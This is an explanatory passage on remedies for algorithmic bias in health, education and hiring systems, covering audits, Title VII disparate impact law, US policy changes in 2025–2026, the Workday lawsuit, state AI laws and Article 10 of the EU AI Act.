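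An organisation can also audit its own systems. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration found racial bias in two of its predictive models, STORM and CAN, although neither used race. They were still revising the models when they reported this. There is much more evidence about what audits find than about whether people receive better treatment after an audit.

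Audits may also teach developers to pass audits, as Törnberg suspects has happened with tests that vary only names.

### Changing the conditions, or not using the system

The health program went wrong because Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients. If that gap narrowed, cost would become a better measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care the doctor recommended, so a health system could probably narrow the gap by hiring more Black doctors. The trial didn't test whether this would also make a cost prediction fairer, though that seems a reasonable inference.

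For other institutions, remedies beyond the data are supported only by argument. Johnson describes a University of Southern California task force that investigated software for detecting cheating in online exams, which made more errors with dark-skinned students. Mike Ananny, a scholar on the task force, argued that the software was only partly at fault. He also blamed the assumption that every student has a quiet room, teachers who trusted the software's warnings, and a business model of large classes with few staff. Training the software on more pictures of dark-skinned students would address only part of this. The university could instead set exams that don't need surveillance, but Johnson gives no evidence on how students would fare.

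Some critics conclude that certain systems should not exist. Kusner and Loftus (2020) suggest two warning signs in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*. One is that a trait such as ethnicity influences nearly all the information the system would use. The other is that earlier attempts to fix a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. They doubt, for example, that predicting crime more accurately would solve the ethical problems of policing.

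This is a sensible test of when to stop repairing a model, but it doesn't cover what will replace the model. The best evidence that an institution can do without a prediction comes from the American jurisdictions that Green describes. They stopped seeking pretrial detention for lesser offences, which removed both the decision and the need to predict, and reoffending did not rise.

A hospital with a limited number of nurses still has to choose patients. If it dropped the software and gave places to the people its doctors saw most often, it could still favor White patients over sicker Black patients. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, White patients averaged 4.9 outpatient visits a year and Black patients 4.3, although the Black patients had more chronic illnesses.

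## Which remedies does the law require or forbid?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal statute on job discrimination, forbids disparate treatment, and since 1971 the Supreme Court has read it as forbidding disparate impact too. A company that sets a separate cutoff for each racial group may narrow a gap in hiring, but it will probably violate the ban on disparate treatment. If it leaves the gap alone, it may violate the ban on disparate impact.

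### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The 1971 case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, concerned a company that required workers to have finished high school or passed an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both shut out Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three steps that a case now follows:

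1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

At the invented company whose managers marked down 100 capable graduates of women's colleges, the model accepts 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, so the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. Under the EEOC's rule of thumb, a ratio below 80% is evidence of disparate impact, so the women can probably satisfy the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

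They are likely to lose at the second. Barocas and Selbst explain that under the Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer has to validate a hiring model by showing that its scores correlate significantly with important parts of the job. The company's model matches its performance records perfectly, but the law doesn't require a perfect match, so much weaker models could also pass. In a file of 100,000 employees, a correlation of only 0.01 is statistically significant, although it accounts for just 0.01% of the variation in performance. Courts differ on how much more than a correlation is needed to show "necessity".

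At the third step, the women could propose a model trained on corrected marks, which would accept all 250 capable women. But a court that compared the two models using the managers' marks would find the old one 100% accurate and the new one only 90% accurate, because it would count 100 of the new model's 1,000 decisions as errors. Barocas and Selbst add that an employer who buys ready-made software can hardly be said to "refuse" an improvement it cannot make.

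Employers face even less legal risk from a model that is "too good", such as one that uses distance from work to predict who will quit, because the only question left is whether the predicted trait matters enough to the job. Courts could catch more faulty models by accepting only tests that measure true minimum requirements for a job, but Barocas and Selbst expect this would nearly end data mining in hiring.

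### Two theories and one adjusted score

Barocas and Selbst trace the difficulty to a conflict between two theories of the purpose of discrimination law. Under the anticlassification theory, the law forbids treating people differently because of their race or another protected trait. Under the antisubordination theory, the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that means considering people's group membership.

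Suppose the sales company gives applicants a test with a pass mark of 70. It finds that Black employees sell as much as white employees who scored eight points higher, so the test underrates them. The company adds eight points to every Black applicant's score. A Black applicant with 65 now has 73 and gets an interview, while a white applicant with 68 does not.

On the antisubordination theory, this is a good remedy, because the test was keeping capable Black applicants out. It also makes the scores more accurate. On the anticlassification theory, it wrongs the white applicant, who would have passed with the same answers if he had been Black. Title VII follows the anticlassification theory here. Its 1991 amendments forbid employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct an error.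 The ban probably also covers a hiring model's score, which works much like a test score.

The company could instead throw out the test results, but that is risky as well. New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored others, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court found that it had discriminated by race. The department would have needed a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. The ruling favours remedies that a company builds in before it scores anyone.

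| Change to a hiring model | Where it uses group membership | Likely position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| New assessors re-mark everyone's work, with the college hidden | Nowhere | Lawful |
| Predict a different measure of job performance | Perhaps in comparing the options | Lawful if the reason is the job, open to challenge if it is racial balance |
| Copy successful records from one group | In training | Unsettled |
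| Add a fairness penalty | In training | Unsettled |
| Add points or set separate cutoffs | In scoring each applicant | Forbidden |

### Proposals for getting round the conflict

Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, wants courts to change what employers must prove. She argues that asking whether a data-mined model is "job related" is circular because its developers chose its inputs for their correlation with the job. Courts should instead ask what the correlation means and whether it is causal. She also reads Title VII as directly prohibiting "classification bias," which occurs when an employer sorts or scores workers in a way that worsens inequality along lines of race, sex or another protected trait. The statute does forbid employers to "classify" workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of such traits. Her reading would help applicants shut out by an accurate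 but unexplained pattern, but it does not explain how an employer could repair the model without classifying people in the process.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone (2019) describes a legal conflict in which an employer must ignore protected traits to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. He proposes changing only the training data. Developers would alter it to resemble the pool of people they believe would exist without structural inequality, then train the model on it. They would not adjust any applicant's score afterwards.

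This keeps race out of the individual decision, which is a legal advantage over adding eight points. But somebody still has to use race to alter the data, and a white applicant who loses a job could object to that. Like resampling, the method doesn't remove the conflict between fairness tests for real applicants, although Cofone presents it as a way to avoid that conflict.

In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang fears that the law will permit biased models and punish attempts to correct them. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed to shield landlords and lenders from disparate impact claims if their algorithms did not use protected traits or close proxies. Leaving out this information is a weak remedy, and the proposal would have rewarded it over most of the stronger ones, which require data on people's groups. The department dropped the shield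 from its final rule. Fear of liability still discourages companies from collecting the data they need to look for bias.

Xiang proposes causal inference, a family of methods for estimating what causes what. American law defines discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected trait. Developers could therefore use race to cancel its causal influence on a score, and courts could distinguish this from using race to make a gap worse. In the example, the company would have to show why the test underrates Black applicants. That is a better question than whether the word "race" appears in the program, but the company often can't answer it from records alone, and the ban on adjusting scores has no exception for causal arguments.

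Kleinberg and colleagues focus on proof. They propose that developers store their models so that investigators can rerun them, which helps under either theory. In the women's-college case, a rerun could show that the college caused the gap, which is what the first step requires.

### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which makes it national policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law that includes such liability. It also directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state law on the subject.

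Agencies then began to change their rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) that the Education Department followed in July 2026 and will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.

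The change that matters most for hiring came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, the opinion reasons, so employers who fear liability will make decisions by race to keep their numbers balanced. It cites New Haven as an example. It would therefore limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it changes all three steps:

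- Applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- Employers need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are related to the job.
- Applicants must prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost.

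On this reading, most of the cases that worried Barocas and Selbst would fail because nobody intended to discriminate. The strongest argument against this reading is *Griggs*, where the company lost although the courts had found no discriminatory intent. According to the opinion, there was at least a serious risk of such intent. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the written test on the day Title VII took effect.

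The opinion also makes some repairs riskier, because it treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company would not be at risk under this rule if it dropped a test question because the question predicts sales badly, but it might be if it dropped the question to hire more Black applicants. Altering training data as Cofone proposes looks legally vulnerable for the same reason.

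Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. Private claims and state-law claims also survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that employers must now weigh whether testing for unintentional bias protects them or exposes them to legal risk.

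The EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action and, by late October, on criminal background checks, as SHRM reported in *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026). The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

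Another proposal could make discrimination harder to find. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted to move towards ending the EEO-1 report, in which employers disclose the make-up of their workforce. Morrissette (2026) urged readers to oppose the plan in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*. The reports can help an investigator decide where to look, but they can't prove that a hiring model is biased because they describe a company's staff rather than its applicants.

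A separate order from July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritize truthfulness and are ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when generating images. The order doesn't regulate private employers, but a developer who wants federal contracts now has a reason to avoid some corrections for representational harm, even when historical accuracy isn't at issue, such as when a user asks for a picture of "a doctor".

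### The Workday case and state laws

*Mobley v. Workday* tests how far private lawsuits can go without the federal government's support. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. Employers that used its platform had rejected him more than 100 times, often within minutes of his applying. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period the case covers.

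On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims she was considering, including one that Workday's software treats gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. She also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 continue. The Justice Department's opinion expressly doesn't address age discrimination, so the age claim doesn't depend on whether a court agrees with the opinion.

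Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not protected traits. That answers a charge of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact, since a qualification can be a proxy for a protected trait. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

State laws on AI discrimination differ. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use zip codes as a proxy for one. A Texas law that took effect the same day forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and states that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. California's October 2025 employment rules let a court consider whether and how well an employer tested its tool for bias, which gives employers a reason to keep testing.

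Colorado's 2024 act was the most ambitious state AI law. As passed, it required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful disparate impact, and it required users to carry out impact assessments. It also addressed the fear Xiang describes by exempting systems used solely to test for discrimination or to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Lawmakers later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate its content, so the 2024 text may not reflect employers' present duties. An executive order of December 2025 singled out the act for criticism and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

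### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

American law mostly addresses hiring systems after they have harmed someone, whereas the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers before they sell them. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for recruitment, credit scoring and many decisions in education and policing.

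The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also suit the place where customers will use the system and the people there. A developer who trained a model only on files from London would have to consider whether it works in a smaller city in the EU.

Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take suitable measures against those biases, and identify gaps in the data. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. As written, this last duty covers the choice of target variable. A company that predicted health costs to find the sickest patients would have to write down its assumption that cost reflects need, which a reviewer could then question.

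The Act allows more use of group membership than American law does. European data protection law generally restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10 of the Act lets developers of high-risk systems process this information where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including artificial data, would not be adequate. They must secure the information, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 10 permits only the processing of data, and the EU's equality laws still govern whether an employer may favour applicants by ethnicity.

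Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, to give developers more time while technical standards were unfinished. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the first group and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for the second. The proposal would also extend the permission to use sensitive data for correcting bias to companies that use AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk. The Parliament and the member states can change these terms before they become law.

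### How far the Act relies on better data

Article 10 works best when people are missing from the records. The company with only 50 older sales staff among 1,000 would have to identify the gap and address it. The duty to remove errors is less effective when managers have marked down graduates of women's colleges, because a developer could examine the file carefully and find nothing wrong. When a hostile workplace actually lowers a group's performance, the records may be relevant, representative and free of errors.

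Other articles cover some of what Article 10 leaves out:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Developers | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| 14 | Developers | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much |
| 15 | Developers | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and limit feedback loops in systems that go on learning |
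| 26 | Employers and other users | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and tell workers about it |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private users | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |

The Act therefore treats bias as more than a fault in the data. Article 9 could justify a different target variable or a decision not to sell a system, and Article 27 requires some users to consider the setting in which they will use it. But none of these articles specifies how equal a system's results must be or which fairness test it should pass. The Act also relies heavily on human oversight, although people in the CV-screening and health-care studies corrected little of a system's bias.

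A private company that uses a hiring model generally falls outside Article 27, which applies to private users mainly when they provide public services, assess credit or price life and health insurance. The company must oversee the model and tell its workers about it, but the Act does not require it to check whether its working hours or sales territories cause one group to score lower.
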